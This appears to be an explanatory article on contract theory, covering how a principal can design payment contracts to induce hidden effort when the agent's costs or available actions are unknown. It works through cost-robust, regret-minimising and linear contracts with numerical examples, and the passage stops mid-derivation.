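# Robust contracts for hidden effort when the agent's costs are unknown

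## What is hidden effort, and why do unknown costs defeat the usual contract?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can use payments to influence what another party does. In its basic model, a principal (she) pays an agent (he) to do a job, and the agent chooses how to do it. For example, an employer pays a worker, an investor funds a startup founder, or a brand pays an influencer to promote its product. The principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did, and the agent bears the cost of doing the job well, so he has a reason to do it badly. Economists call this problem hidden effort, or moral hazard.

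The usual remedy is to pay for results. Bengt Holmström, in 1979, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in 1983, worked out much of the theory, and their methods are still in textbooks. To use them, a principal must know what each way of doing the job costs the agent, and often she cannot find out. A brand, for example, cannot see how many hours an influencer spent on a sponsored post, or what else the influencer could have done with that time.

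### A project that yields 200 or nothing

A project yields 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can choose high effort, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs him 25, or low effort, which succeeds with probability 0.1 and costs him nothing. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, calls each way of working an action and records it as a pair (F, c), where F is the probability distribution over outcomes and c is the agent's cost. Nothing else about the work matters for pay. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected money.

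High effort creates an expected surplus of 100 − 25 = 75, low effort one of 20. If the principal could watch the agent, she would pay him 25 for high effort and keep 75. She cannot, so she has to attach payments to outcomes. Write w₁ for the payment after success and w₀ for the payment after failure. The agent chooses high effort only if

0.5·w₁ + 0.5·w₀ − 25 ≥ 0.1·w₁ + 0.9·w₀.

Under this incentive constraint, the agent must earn at least as much from the intended action as from any other he has. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the constraint simplifies to 0.4·(w₁ − w₀) ≥ 25. The gap between the two payments must therefore be at least 25/0.4 = 62.5.

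The constraint fixes the gap between the payments but not their level. Limited liability adds the requirement that the agent never receive less than zero, so the principal sets w₀ = 0 and offers a bonus of 62.5 for success. Her expected payment is 0.5 × 62.5 = 31.25, which leaves her 100 − 31.25 = 68.75 and leaves the agent 6.25 after his cost of 25. Economists call this surplus his rent. He receives it because low effort still succeeds one time in ten, which makes it worth 0.1 × 62.5 = 6.25 to him, and high effort has to match that. The principal still earns far more than the 20 she would get by paying nothing.

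Without limited liability, the rent would disappear. As Carroll explains, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 75 and let him keep whatever it yields. The agent would then choose to work hard, because effort adds 80 to expected output and costs him 25. But he would lose the 75 if the project failed, and many agents do not have the money, or live under laws that forbid such terms. Unlike the bonus, the sale leads the agent to make the right choice of effort whatever it costs him, and a mistake about that cost can only lead the principal to ask the wrong price.

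The same calculation works with more outcomes and more actions. The principal fixes an action she would like the agent to take, writes down one incentive constraint for each alternative, and finds the non-negative payments that satisfy all the constraints at the lowest expected cost. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. She solves one program for each action, then picks the action that leaves her the most. The result is the cost-aware contract, the best one for a principal who knows the costs exactly. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents this method, which goes back to Grossman and Hart.

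### When the cost is 26

Suppose high effort actually costs 26, but the principal still believes it costs 25 and offers a bonus of 62.5. High effort earns the agent 31.25 − 26 = 5.25, while low effort still earns him 6.25, so he shirks. The project then succeeds one time in ten, and the principal gets 0.1 × (200 − 62.5) = 13.75. Her 4 per cent error in estimating the agent's cost has reduced her payoff by four fifths, and she would have done better to offer no bonus.

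Overestimating the agent's cost reduces the principal's payoff only slightly. A bonus of 65, which is right for a cost of 26, also induces high effort from an agent whose cost is 25, and leaves the principal 67.5 instead of 68.75.

The collapse does not depend on these numbers. If the agent strictly preferred the intended action to all others, the principal could reduce every payment slightly and he would still choose it. So the cheapest contract for any action he would not take unpaid leaves him indifferent between that action and another, and even a tiny rise in the cost of the intended action makes him switch. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions, costing 0, 1 and 2, in which the best contract pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise, and the principal earns 3.5. If the most expensive action costs slightly more than 2, the agent switches to the middle one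 and her payoff drops to 2.5.

Theorists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a small change to the contract would make him strictly prefer that action. This is a fair defence for ties, but it does not help when the agent's costs are unknown, because the principal can add a small safety margin only if she knows roughly which payments make him indifferent.

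Besides misjudging costs, the principal may overlook an action altogether, as Carroll warns. Suppose the agent also knows a shortcut that costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Under the bonus of 62.5, the shortcut earns him 8.75, more than either action on her list, so he takes it and she gets 41.25.

### What the principal can and cannot put in the contract

A principal who knew the agent's costs could cover them. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the Active Systems school, a tradition of control theory that began in the Soviet Union, prefers compensating the agent for his cost to paying him a fixed share of output. That preference suits a principal who knows the agent's cost function.

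A principal who can neither check the agent's costs nor write them into the contract cannot reimburse them. A clause that pays the agent his costs plus a margin needs a cost figure that a court could verify. Without one, the agent will report whatever figure pays him most. If a higher reported cost brings a higher bonus, an agent whose cost is 25 will say 30. The principal also cannot pay for effort directly, because nobody could establish afterwards whether the agent had exerted it.

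That leaves the outcome, which both sides see, and whatever the principal knows about how actions affect outcomes. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) assumes this division of knowledge. The principal buys text from a firm that runs several language models, some good and expensive, some cheap. She knows which models the firm has and can learn from past data how often each one produces text of a given quality. She does not know what each model costs to run, because that depends on details inside the firm. Many other relationships are similar. Someone who has commissioned a hundred similar projects may know roughly how often careful work succeeds but have almost no idea what it costs this particular agent.

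The principal may know an upper bound on the agent's cost even if she doesn't know the exact cost. For example, a rival's quote or a table of local wages may show that high effort costs no more than 30.

### A prior over costs

The traditional approach to unknown costs is Bayesian. The principal treats the cost as a random draw from a known prior distribution and picks the contract with the highest average payoff. Suppose she thinks that high effort costs 25 or 26, with probability q on 26. A bonus of 62.5 brings her 68.75 − 55q on average, and a bonus of 65 brings her 67.5 at either cost. The higher bonus is better for her when q exceeds about 2.3 per cent, so even a slight doubt justifies paying more. If the possible costs are instead 25 and 45, a bonus that works for both is 112.5. This leaves her 43.75, so it is worthwhile only if q, now the probability of 45, is above about 45 per cent.

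Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2021) model this kind of problem in *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*. Each action i takes a known number of units of effort, γᵢ. The agent has a private cost c per unit, so the action costs him c·γᵢ, and the principal knows the distribution G from which c is drawn. She offers a menu of contracts, and the agent picks one. The menu must be designed so that an agent with a given cost prefers the contract meant for him and, having picked it, prefers the action she intended.

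Their worked example has a cheap agent (c = 1) and a dear one (c = 4), equally likely. There are four actions:

- doing nothing, which takes no effort and yields nothing;
- a light action, which takes 1 unit and yields 10 for sure;
- a middle action, which takes 3 units and yields 10 or 30 with equal chances;
- a heavy action, which takes 10 units and yields 30 for sure.

The menu has one contract that pays 14 when the outcome is 30 and another that pays 4 when the outcome is 10. The low-cost agent picks the first contract, takes the heavy action and earns 4 after his costs. He would earn only 3 from the other contract. The high-cost agent picks the second contract, takes the light action and just covers his cost. The principal earns 11 on average.

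If the principal could see the action, she could induce any plan that never gives a lower-cost agent less work than a higher-cost one. When effort is hidden, some of these plans become impossible, whatever menu of contracts she offers. In this example, no payments will get both agents to take the middle action. If the low-cost agent takes the heavy action and the high-cost agent takes the light one, together they produce the same mix of outcomes at a joint cost of 14 instead of 15.

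For costs that vary continuously, Alon and colleagues show that on average the principal pays for effort at the *virtual cost*

φ(c) = c + G(c)/g(c),

where g is the density of the distribution, plus whatever the agent with the highest cost earns. The added term reflects the agent's private knowledge: whatever she offers a dear agent, a cheaper one can claim by posing as him. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, G(c)/g(c) equals c and the virtual cost is 2c. The principal should then choose actions as if effort cost twice what it does, and so ask for less of it than would be efficient. Alon and colleagues prove that this rule gives the optimal menu for evenly spread costs, provided that no costly action is worth buying from the agent with the highest cost. They left open whether the same method works for other distributions.

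The virtual cost depends on the density at each point, so a principal who knows only the range of possible costs cannot compute it. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) object to mechanism design in general that a designer is unlikely to know the distribution, and that even if she does, the other party may not share her beliefs. A buyer with thousands of past transactions might reasonably estimate a prior, but one hiring for a single unusual job has to guess. In the example with costs of 25 and 45, that guess determines which of two very different bonuses she offers.

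### Three aims without a prior

Economists call uncertainty to which a person attaches no probabilities *Knightian*, after Frank Knight. A principal facing it cannot maximise her average payoff, so she needs another standard for judging contracts. Economists have proposed three.

She can look for a contract that induces the action she wants whatever the cost turns out to be. Saig and colleagues fix a target action and a bound b, and call a contract cost-robust if it induces the target for every list of action costs in which the highest and lowest differ by at most b. Low effort is free in the running example, so b is the highest cost that high effort might have.

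The principal can instead choose the contract with the best worst case. In Carroll's definition, a contract guarantees her a payoff v if, whatever actions the agent has in addition to those she knows about, one of his best choices leaves her at least v. The payoff guarantee is the highest such v. This definition allows for costs lower than she assumed, but not higher. If she assumes high effort costs the agent 25 and it costs him only 20, he has, in effect, an additional action. If it costs him 26, he lacks an action she was counting on, so a careful principal assumes the highest cost she considers possible.

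Or she can try to limit how much she will wish she had known. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024), in *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, start from a set C of possible costs and define the regret of a contract Γ as

R(Γ) = sup over c in C of { OPT(c) − U(Γ, c) },

where OPT(c) is what the principal could have earned had she known the costs c, and U(Γ, c) is what she earns with Γ. Regret is thus the largest gap between the two. An older criterion uses a ratio where regret uses a difference. Hurwicz and Shapiro, whose result *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* recounts, judged contracts by the worst-case ratio of the payoff to the best attainable with full information. They found that a fixed share of output does best when costs are quadratic with an unknown parameter.

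If high effort in the running example costs somewhere between 20 and 30, all three aims lead to the same bonus, 75. It induces high effort throughout the range and leaves the principal 62.5, at most 12.5 less than she could have earned had she known the cost. If the range is wider, from 20 to 70, the aims no longer all lead to the same bonus. The table gives the best single bonus for each aim and what the principal earns with it at three possible costs.

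| Aim | Bonus | Payoff if cost is 20 | Payoff if cost is 45 | Payoff if cost is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induce high effort at every cost | 175 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Maximise the payoff guarantee | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Minimise regret | 116.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 8.3 |
| Knows the cost | 50, 112.5 or 0 | 75 | 43.75 | 20 |

The regret-minimising bonus of 116.7 balances two losses. A higher bonus would overpay an agent whose cost is 20 by more, and a lower one would lose high effort from agents in the middle of the cost range, whose high effort is still worth a lot. With this bonus, the largest loss of each kind is 33.3.

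The bonus of 175 looks foolish because it secures high effort but leaves the principal worse off than if she had done without it. The problem is the choice of target. Saig and colleagues have the principal work out a contract for each action she might target, then pick the best one. In this example, if she compares guaranteed payoffs, she should stop targeting high effort once its highest possible cost exceeds 64.

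## Which contract works for every cost the agent might have?

If high effort costs the agent between 20 and 30, a bonus of 75 induces it at every cost in that range, because 75 is the bonus needed when the cost is 30. The cost-robust contracts of Saig and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of actions and outcomes, provided the principal knows the outcome distributions and the bound b on the spread of costs.

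### Reducing all possible costs to one worst case

Write t(j) for the payment after outcome j, f for the target's distribution over outcomes, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the distributions of the alternatives. If the target costs c and alternative i costs cᵢ, the incentive constraint is

E_f[t] − E_gᵢ[t] ≥ c − cᵢ,

where E_f[t] is the payment the agent expects if he takes the target and E_gᵢ[t] the payment he expects from alternative i. Costs enter only through the difference c − cᵢ. That difference never exceeds b, and it equals b for every alternative at once if the target costs b and everything else is free. The principal cannot rule this case out, so her contract must satisfy

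E_f[t] − E_gᵢ[t] ≥ b for every alternative i.

A contract that satisfies these constraints also works for all other admissible costs, since those costs only make the right-hand sides smaller. So the principal faces one constraint per alternative, as she would if she knew the costs, but with b in place of each cost difference.

Finding the cheapest payments is again a linear program, but the objective depends on the buyer. A buyer with a fixed budget wants to minimise the largest payment she might have to make, while one who signs many such contracts cares more about her expected payment.

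### Payments as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test for whether the agent took the target action is a function ψ that gives, for each outcome j, the probability of answering yes. Every contract t defines such a test. If B is the contract's largest payment, then ψ(j) = t(j)/B lies between 0 and 1, and paying t(j) is the same in expectation as running the test and paying B if the answer is yes.

The statistician can err by answering yes when the agent took an alternative, which is a false positive, or no when he took the target, a false negative. Let FN be the probability of a false negative and FP the probability of a false positive under whichever alternative makes it most likely. An agent who takes the target expects B·(1 − FN), and one who takes an alternative expects at most B·FP. The constraints therefore become

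B·(1 − FN) − B·FP ≥ b.

With total error R = FP + FN, this rearranges to B ≥ b/(1 − R). The smallest budget that works is b/(1 − R) for the test with the smallest R.

Expected pay follows in the same way. Let TP = 1 − FN be the probability that the test recognises the target. The principal expects to pay B·TP, and the lowest B a given test allows is b/(TP − FP), so she expects to pay

b·TP/(TP − FP) = b/(1 − ρ), where ρ = FP/TP.

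To minimise expected pay, she should use the test with the lowest ratio of false to true positives. With a perfect test, R and ρ are both zero and she pays b, the most by which the target's cost can exceed that of an alternative. As the test gets closer to guessing, the amount she pays rises without limit. Changing b scales every payment in proportion but doesn't change which test she should use.

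The bonus of 75 fits this pattern. Success counts as evidence of high effort, so FP = 0.1, FN = 0.5 and R = 0.6. With b = 30, the budget is 30/0.4 = 75, and with ρ = 0.2, the expected payment is 30/0.8 = 37.5.

### One alternative: the Neyman–Pearson lemma

The link between contracts and tests first appeared for two actions and known costs. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, consider a client, such as a hospital, who pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The provider privately chooses how many training examples to use. The client sees only how many of m test cases the classifier gets right. If the provider can choose only between a small dataset and a large one, the contract with the smallest budget pays

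B = (c₂ − c₁)/TV(f₂, f₁)

after every outcome that is at least as likely under the large dataset as under the small one, and nothing after the others. TV is the total variation distance: take the outcomes that f₂ makes more likely than f₁ does, and add up the differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

This rule is known in statistics as the likelihood-ratio test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test between two distributions has a total error below 1 − TV, and the likelihood-ratio test attains this minimum. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld derived the contract by linear programming, without using the lemma, and showed that their result implies the lemma. The formula depends only on the difference between the costs, so a client who knows only that this difference is at most b can use b instead.

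Similar contracts appear in other settings. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), the agent's high or low effort affects a linear system that evolves over time, and the best contract applies a likelihood-ratio test to the series of measurements. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) covers hidden quality instead of hidden effort. The agent knows how good his product is and decides whether to run a trial, and the contract caps his reward according to the trial's evidence.

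Minimising the budget and minimising expected pay can lead to very different contracts. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that, when the agent has two actions, the principal minimises expected pay by paying only for the outcome with the highest ratio f₂(j)/f₁(j). Suppose a careless provider's classifier gets each of 15 test cases right with probability 0.5, a careful provider's with probability 0.8, and care costs 1 more. The smallest-budget contract pays 1.27 for ten or more correct answers, and the client expects to pay 1.19. The contract with the lowest expected pay pays 28.4 for a perfect score and nothing otherwise. A careful provider gets a perfect score 3.5 per cent of the time, so the client expects to pay barely more than 1. Saig and colleagues consider such a contract impractical because even a slightly risk-averse provider would object to it, and because the required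 payment grows exponentially with the number of test cases.

More evidence makes the smallest-budget contract cheaper. In the same example, the client needs a budget of 3.33 if she checks one case, 1.27 if she checks fifteen and 1.02 if she checks fifty. But checking also costs money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) let the principal look at a cheap signal before deciding whether to pay for a closer inspection. In one of their examples, inspection uses up the whole gain from the work, because good work is worth 2 and costs the agent 1, the cheap signal reveals nothing and an inspection costs 1. They assume that the principal knows the agent's costs. But once she has chosen which signals to inspect, she finds the payments by solving a linear program, and she could replace the cost differences with b there too.

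### Several alternatives: the least favourable mixture

When the agent has several alternatives to the target action, the test must separate the target from all of them at once, because a contract designed against one alternative may reward another. Statisticians call such a test composite.

Suppose an agency hires a translator, and the client then praises the accuracy, praises the style or complains. Careful work leads to these outcomes with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Neglecting style leads to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and neglecting accuracy to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The agency knows that b = 10. To stop the translator from neglecting style, it could pay a bonus of 33.3 whenever the client praises the style. But he would then do best to neglect accuracy, since that earns him the bonus with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4.

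The solution is to test the target against a mixture of the alternatives. If the translator tossed a coin to choose between his two shortcuts, the outcome probabilities would be (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Careful work raises the probability of each kind of praise by 0.1 relative to this mixture, so the total variation distance is 0.2 and the agency pays 10/0.2 = 50 for praise of either kind. The translator then expects 40 from careful work and 30 from either shortcut, which is the required gap of 10.

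A contract that pays at least b more under the target than under each alternative also pays at least b more than under any mixture of them. So each mixture g sets a floor on the budget, b/TV(f, g), and the highest floor comes from the mixture that lies closest to the target. Statisticians call it the least favourable mixture. By the minimax theorem of game theory, some contract reaches this floor exactly, so

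lowest budget = b / min over g of TV(f, g).

The contract pays B for outcomes that are more likely under the target than under this mixture and nothing for those that are less likely. It may pay part of B for outcomes that are equally likely under both. For expected pay, the same argument gives

ρ = max over g of min over j of g(j)/f(j).

For the translator, this is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and expected pay is 10/0.25 = 40. Here the contract with the smallest budget also has the lowest expected pay.

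These formulas also imply that no budget is large enough to induce the target if some mixture of alternatives reproduces its distribution exactly, because the distance is then zero. Dütting and colleagues present a weaker condition, which Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991. When the principal knows the costs, she can induce an action unless a mixture of the others yields the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. She needs the stricter condition when she knows only the spread, because she has to allow for costs that make the mixture cheaper.

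If a project can only succeed or fail, a principal who knows only the spread of the agent's costs can target just two actions: the one most likely to succeed and the one least likely to. For example, the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.3, halfway between low effort at 0.1 and high effort at 0.5. It costs 10, less than the 12.5 average cost of mixing the two evenly when low effort costs nothing and high effort costs 25. She cannot induce the shortcut, although she could do so with a bonus of 50 if she knew the costs.

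### When a threshold is enough

Many real contracts pay a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold. This is the best cost-robust form when outcomes satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. The property holds if actions and outcomes can be ranked so that, for any two actions, the ratio of an outcome's probability under the better action to its probability under the worse one rises with the outcome. A better outcome is then stronger evidence that the agent took the better action.

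Suppose that this property holds and that the target is the best action. The target is then more likely than the second-best action to produce each outcome from some threshold upwards, so the smallest-budget contract pays B at those outcomes. Every worse action reaches the threshold less often than the second-best one does, so this contract deters them too. The least favourable mixture therefore consists of the second-best action alone. To minimise expected pay instead, the principal pays only at the best outcome.

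This argument relies on every alternative having the same worst-case cost difference, b. If the principal knows the costs, the monotone likelihood ratio property no longer guarantees a threshold. *Delegated Classification* contains a counterexample with three actions, which cost 0, 0.45 and 1 and have outcome distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.35, 0.55). The smallest-budget contract for the most expensive action pays 1.9 for the middle outcome and 2.6 for the top one. The middle payment is partial because paying for that outcome makes the cheapest action less attractive relative to the most expensive one, but makes the 0.45 action more attractive. A contract that pays the same amount for every outcome it rewards needs a budget of at least 2.7.

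If the principal knows only that these costs differ by at most 1, she has to allow for the 0.45 action being free, and that action becomes the only alternative that matters. The best contract then pays 4 for the top outcome and nothing for any other. It is simpler than the contract she would use if she knew the costs, and its budget is about 50% larger.

For known costs, Saig and colleagues show that the smallest-budget contract again has a threshold form if the probability of clearing the threshold also rises with an action's cost at a diminishing rate. They computed smallest-budget contracts from a database of real learning curves, which record how accuracy improves with more training data, and more than 85 per cent had a threshold form. Using only simple contracts generally raised the budget by less than 1 per cent.

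Without such structure, finding the cheapest contract that pays either B or nothing is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The proof uses cases where the target costs 1 and every alternative costs 0. These cases are exactly the cost-robust problem with b = 1, so finding the cheapest all-or-nothing contract is NP-hard there too. If the principal allows partial payments, a linear program finds the best contract quickly.

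### An example with three ways of working

A client commissions a piece of work that can turn out poor, fair or good. She knows how often each way of working leads to each result, and that b = 10. She does not know the agent's true costs, which are in the last column.

| Way of working | Poor | Fair | Good | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6 |
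| Careful (target) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 |

The monotone likelihood ratio property holds, so ordinary work is the only alternative that matters. A good result is the only result more likely under careful work than under ordinary work, and the difference is 0.3. The client therefore pays 10/0.3 = 33.3 for a good result and nothing otherwise. Treated as a test of careful work, this contract has a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4, so R is 0.7 and b/(1 − R) is again 33.3. The ratio ρ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the client expects to pay 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20.

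If the client knew the true costs, she would pay 20 for a good result. Careful work makes a good result more likely than hasty work does by 0.5, so this bonus raises the agent's expected pay by 0.5 × 20 = 10, which covers the extra cost of careful work. A bonus of 13.3 would be enough to deter ordinary work, which costs only 4 less than careful work. With the bonus of 20, the client would expect to pay 12, compared with 20 under the cost-robust contract. The cost-robust contract is 1.67 times as expensive, both in its largest payment and on average.

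This premium has a general limit. Let a be the smallest cost difference between the target and any alternative, and suppose it is positive. A contract that works for the true costs pays at least c − cᵢ, and so at least a, more under the target than under alternative i. If the client multiplies every payment by b/a, each of these gaps grows to at least b, and the contract becomes cost-robust. The best cost-robust contract therefore costs at most b/a times as much as the best contract for known costs. In the example, a is 4 and the limit is 2.5.

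The actual ratio is lower because hasty work determines the cost-aware bonus, and its cost already differs from the target's by the full 10. The ratio would reach 2.5 if hasty and ordinary work were both free and careful work cost 4. The cost-aware bonus would then be 13.3, and the client would pay extra because her bound of 10 was far above the true spread. The limit can also be much higher than the actual ratio. If ordinary work cost 9.9, b/a would be 100, but the ratio would still be 1.67. If ordinary work were free and careful work cost 10, the two contracts would be identical and robustness would cost nothing.

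The higher pay gives the client a wide margin for error. With hasty and ordinary work at their true costs, the bonus of 33.3 induces careful work until its cost reaches 16, while the cost-aware bonus of 20 fails once careful work costs more than 10.

### What the client still has to know

The contract protects the principal against mistakes about costs but not against mistakes about outcomes. In *Delegated Classification*, the principal is a client who estimates the learning curve by training classifiers on a small pilot dataset and extrapolating. When she underestimated how accurate the classifier would become, the accuracy she obtained fell gradually as the error grew. When she overestimated it even slightly, the provider chose the smallest dataset available and accuracy collapsed.

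In the example with three ways of working, if the client believes careful work leads to a good result with probability 0.6 but the true probability is 0.5, the bonus of 33.3 makes careful work worth only 6.7 more to the agent than ordinary work. He will switch to ordinary work if careful work costs him more than 6.7 extra. If she believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.6, she offers a bonus of 50 and still gets careful work, but overpays. She also needs a complete list of his possible actions.

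The client also needs a sound value for b. If she sets it too high, she overpays in proportion, and if she sets it too low, she risks losing the target altogether. The bound covers only differences between costs, so an agent whose every option costs him at least 100 may turn the job down. This problem does not arise if he can do nothing at no cost. Otherwise, as Saig and colleagues point out, the client can add the cost of his cheapest action to every payment. That leaves his ranking of the actions unchanged, but she needs an upper limit on that cost too.

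Ties matter less here than in the cost-aware contract. The agent is indifferent only if the target costs exactly b more than the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from it, and the client can guard against even that case with a small increase in pay. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent who may take any action that leaves him less than δ short of his best payoff, and who picks the one that is worst for the client. A contract designed for b + δ instead of b protects her against such an agent, because the target then gives him at least δ more than every alternative at all admissible costs. In the example, a δ of 1 raises the expected payment from 20 to 22.

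The principal can lose more without a fixed target. Bacchiocchi and colleagues measure rewards and costs on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the principal, who knows the costs, choose the best contract against this agent. They prove that she loses at most 2√δ − δ, which is 0.19 when δ = 0.01, compared with facing an agent who always picks his best action and breaks ties in her favour. They also construct examples with many actions in which the loss comes close to this bound.

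Fixing the target action can lead to absurd contracts. Suppose the client wants to induce ordinary work for every cost pattern with a spread of 10. Careful work might then cost the agent 10 less than ordinary work, so her contract must deter it. The best contract pays 100 for a fair result and nothing for a good one. She expects to pay 40, twice what she would expect to pay for careful work, to prevent the agent from doing a better job, which a sensible client would not mind. But if she stops insisting on one action and looks for the contract with the best worst-case payoff over an arbitrary set of possible costs, the best contract becomes much harder to compute. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi proved this problem APX-hard, which means that unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best contract in every case.

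## What can the principal guarantee when she does not know all the agent's options?

The cost-robust contract works only if the principal knows all the agent's possible actions. In the running example, suppose she knows that high effort costs at most 30, so she offers a bonus of 75 and expects to keep at least 62.5. If high effort costs 30 and the agent also knows a free method that succeeds slightly more often than low effort, he will use that method and she will keep only about 12.5.

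Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who admits that her list may be incomplete. She knows a set A₀ of actions that the agent can take. His true set A contains everything in A₀ and possibly more, and an unknown action may have any outcome distribution and any cost from zero upwards. The outcome is an output y, measured in money, and the lowest possible output is 0. A contract w pays w(y), which is never negative. Both parties are risk-neutral, and at least one known action yields more than it costs. The agent knows A, but the principal does not, so she judges each contract by its payoff guarantee, which can now be written as

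V(w) = inf over A ⊇ A₀ of E[y − w(y)],

where the expectation uses the action the agent would choose from A, and "inf" stands for the lowest value that her payoff can approach.

This much uncertainty makes the problem easier to solve than it is for an arbitrary set of possible costs. In Carroll's model, the best contract has a one-line formula.

### What a share of output guarantees

Suppose the principal pays the agent a fixed share α of output. He can always fall back on the known actions, so he never settles for less than the best of them would earn him:

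U₀ = max over (F, c) in A₀ of { α·E_F[y] − c }.

Since costs are never negative, his expected payment is at least as large as his payoff, and therefore at least U₀. For every unit she pays him, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units. Whatever else the agent can do, she earns at least

(1 − α)/α · U₀.

Sylvain Chassang published the same calculation in 2013.

In the running example, a half share means a bonus of 100 for success. The agent then gets 50 − 25 = 25 from high effort and 10 from low effort, so U₀ is 25. The principal keeps one unit for every unit she pays him, so she earns at least 25.

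The principal cannot count on more than 25. Suppose the agent also knows a free action that succeeds slightly more than one time in four, giving an expected output just above 50. It earns him just over 25, so he prefers it to high effort, and she is left with just over 25. An action with a lower expected output would leave her with less, but he would not choose it.

The table gives the same calculation for other bonuses. The last column assumes that the agent has no actions beyond high and low effort.

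| Bonus | Share of output | Agent's payoff from known actions (U₀) | Success rate of the worst unknown action | Guarantee | Payoff if her list is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | none | 20 | 20 |
| 62.5 | 31.25% | 6.25 | 0.10 | 13.75 | 68.75 |
| 75 | 37.5% | 12.5 | 0.17 | 20.8 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 25 | 0.25 | 25 | 50 |
| 125 | 62.5% | 37.5 | 0.30 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 150 | 75% | 50 | 0.33 | 16.7 | 25 |

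The cost-aware bonus of 62.5 guarantees the principal only 13.75, less than paying nothing. It leaves the agent so little rent that he would abandon high effort for almost any free action. A larger bonus makes him harder to tempt away, but it also leaves the principal less from each success, and the guarantee is highest at a bonus of 100. At that bonus, the shortcut that costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.3 would earn the agent 20, so he stays with high effort and the principal gets 50, compared with 41.25 under the bonus of 62.5.

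### Why no other kind of contract guarantees more

When a project can only succeed or fail, any contract that pays nothing for failure pays a share of output, so the example needs a third output to show whether the shape of a contract matters. Suppose careful work costs the agent 25 and yields 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The only other known action is to do nothing, which yields 0. If these were the agent's only options, the principal could pay 100 for an output of 200 and nothing otherwise, or she could pay a quarter of output. Either contract would cost her 25 on average and leave her 75.

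Once unknown actions are possible, paying only for the top output becomes a poor choice. Under a bonus of B, careful work earns the agent 0.25B − 25. A free action that yields 200 with probability p and 0 otherwise earns him pB, so it tempts him as soon as p exceeds 0.25 − 25/B. The principal's guarantee is therefore

(0.25 − 25/B)·(200 − B),

which is never more than about 4.3, at a bonus of about 141. A half share guarantees 25 here, as it did in the two-outcome example, because careful work again has an expected output of 100 and a cost of 25. The bonus does badly because the agent can collect it without ever producing the middle output, on which the principal earns 100 clear.

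Carroll proves that, whatever the known actions are, some linear contract guarantees the principal at least as much as any other contract. In the proof, he takes any contract that guarantees her more than zero, and at least what she would get by paying nothing, and turns it into a linear one without lowering its guarantee.

A contract can be plotted as a curve on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis. Each action corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected output and expected payment. This point is a probability-weighted average of points on the curve, so it lies in the curve's convex hull, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the curve. For the bonus of 141, the convex hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (100, 0) and (200, 141).

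The agent never accepts an expected payment below U₀, which is 10.4 for this bonus, so every action he might choose lies on or above the horizontal line at that height. Any point of the region above that line could be a free action unknown to the principal. Her profit at a point is its horizontal coordinate minus its vertical one. The point with the lowest profit, Q, is where the horizontal line meets the left edge of the region. Q cannot lie above the line, because mixing a small chance of zero output into the action would then lower her profit and still leave the agent with more than U₀. In the example, Q is (14.6, 10.4), where her profit is 4.3.

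Because Q is on the edge of the region, one can draw a straight line through it that has the whole region on or below it. This is a support line. Read as a contract, it pays

w′(y) = αy + β.

For the bonus of 141, the support line is the left edge of the triangle, so w′ pays 70.7 per cent of output.

Now suppose the principal offers w′ instead. It pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so the known actions earn the agent at least as much as before, and his expected payment still cannot fall below U₀. Under w′, every action corresponds to a point on the line. The line's slope is between 0 and 1, so the agent's payment and the principal's profit increase together along it. Whatever action the agent takes, its point is at Q or further up the line, and the principal earns at least as much as at Q.

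The payment at zero output, β, is not negative, because w′ pays at least as much there as the old contract did. The principal can therefore subtract β from every payment, which saves her β without changing which action the agent prefers. The resulting linear contract guarantees her at least as much as the original. Since the guarantee of a linear contract varies continuously with the share α, some α between 0 and 1 maximizes it.

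In the example, replacing the bonus of 141 with a share of 70.7 per cent raises the guarantee from 4.3 to 18.9. The agent is now also paid for the middle output, so careful work is worth 45.7 to him instead of 10.4, and a free action must pay him much more to tempt him. Lowering the share to a half raises the guarantee further, to 25.

In algebra, the support line expresses an inequality that holds for every output:

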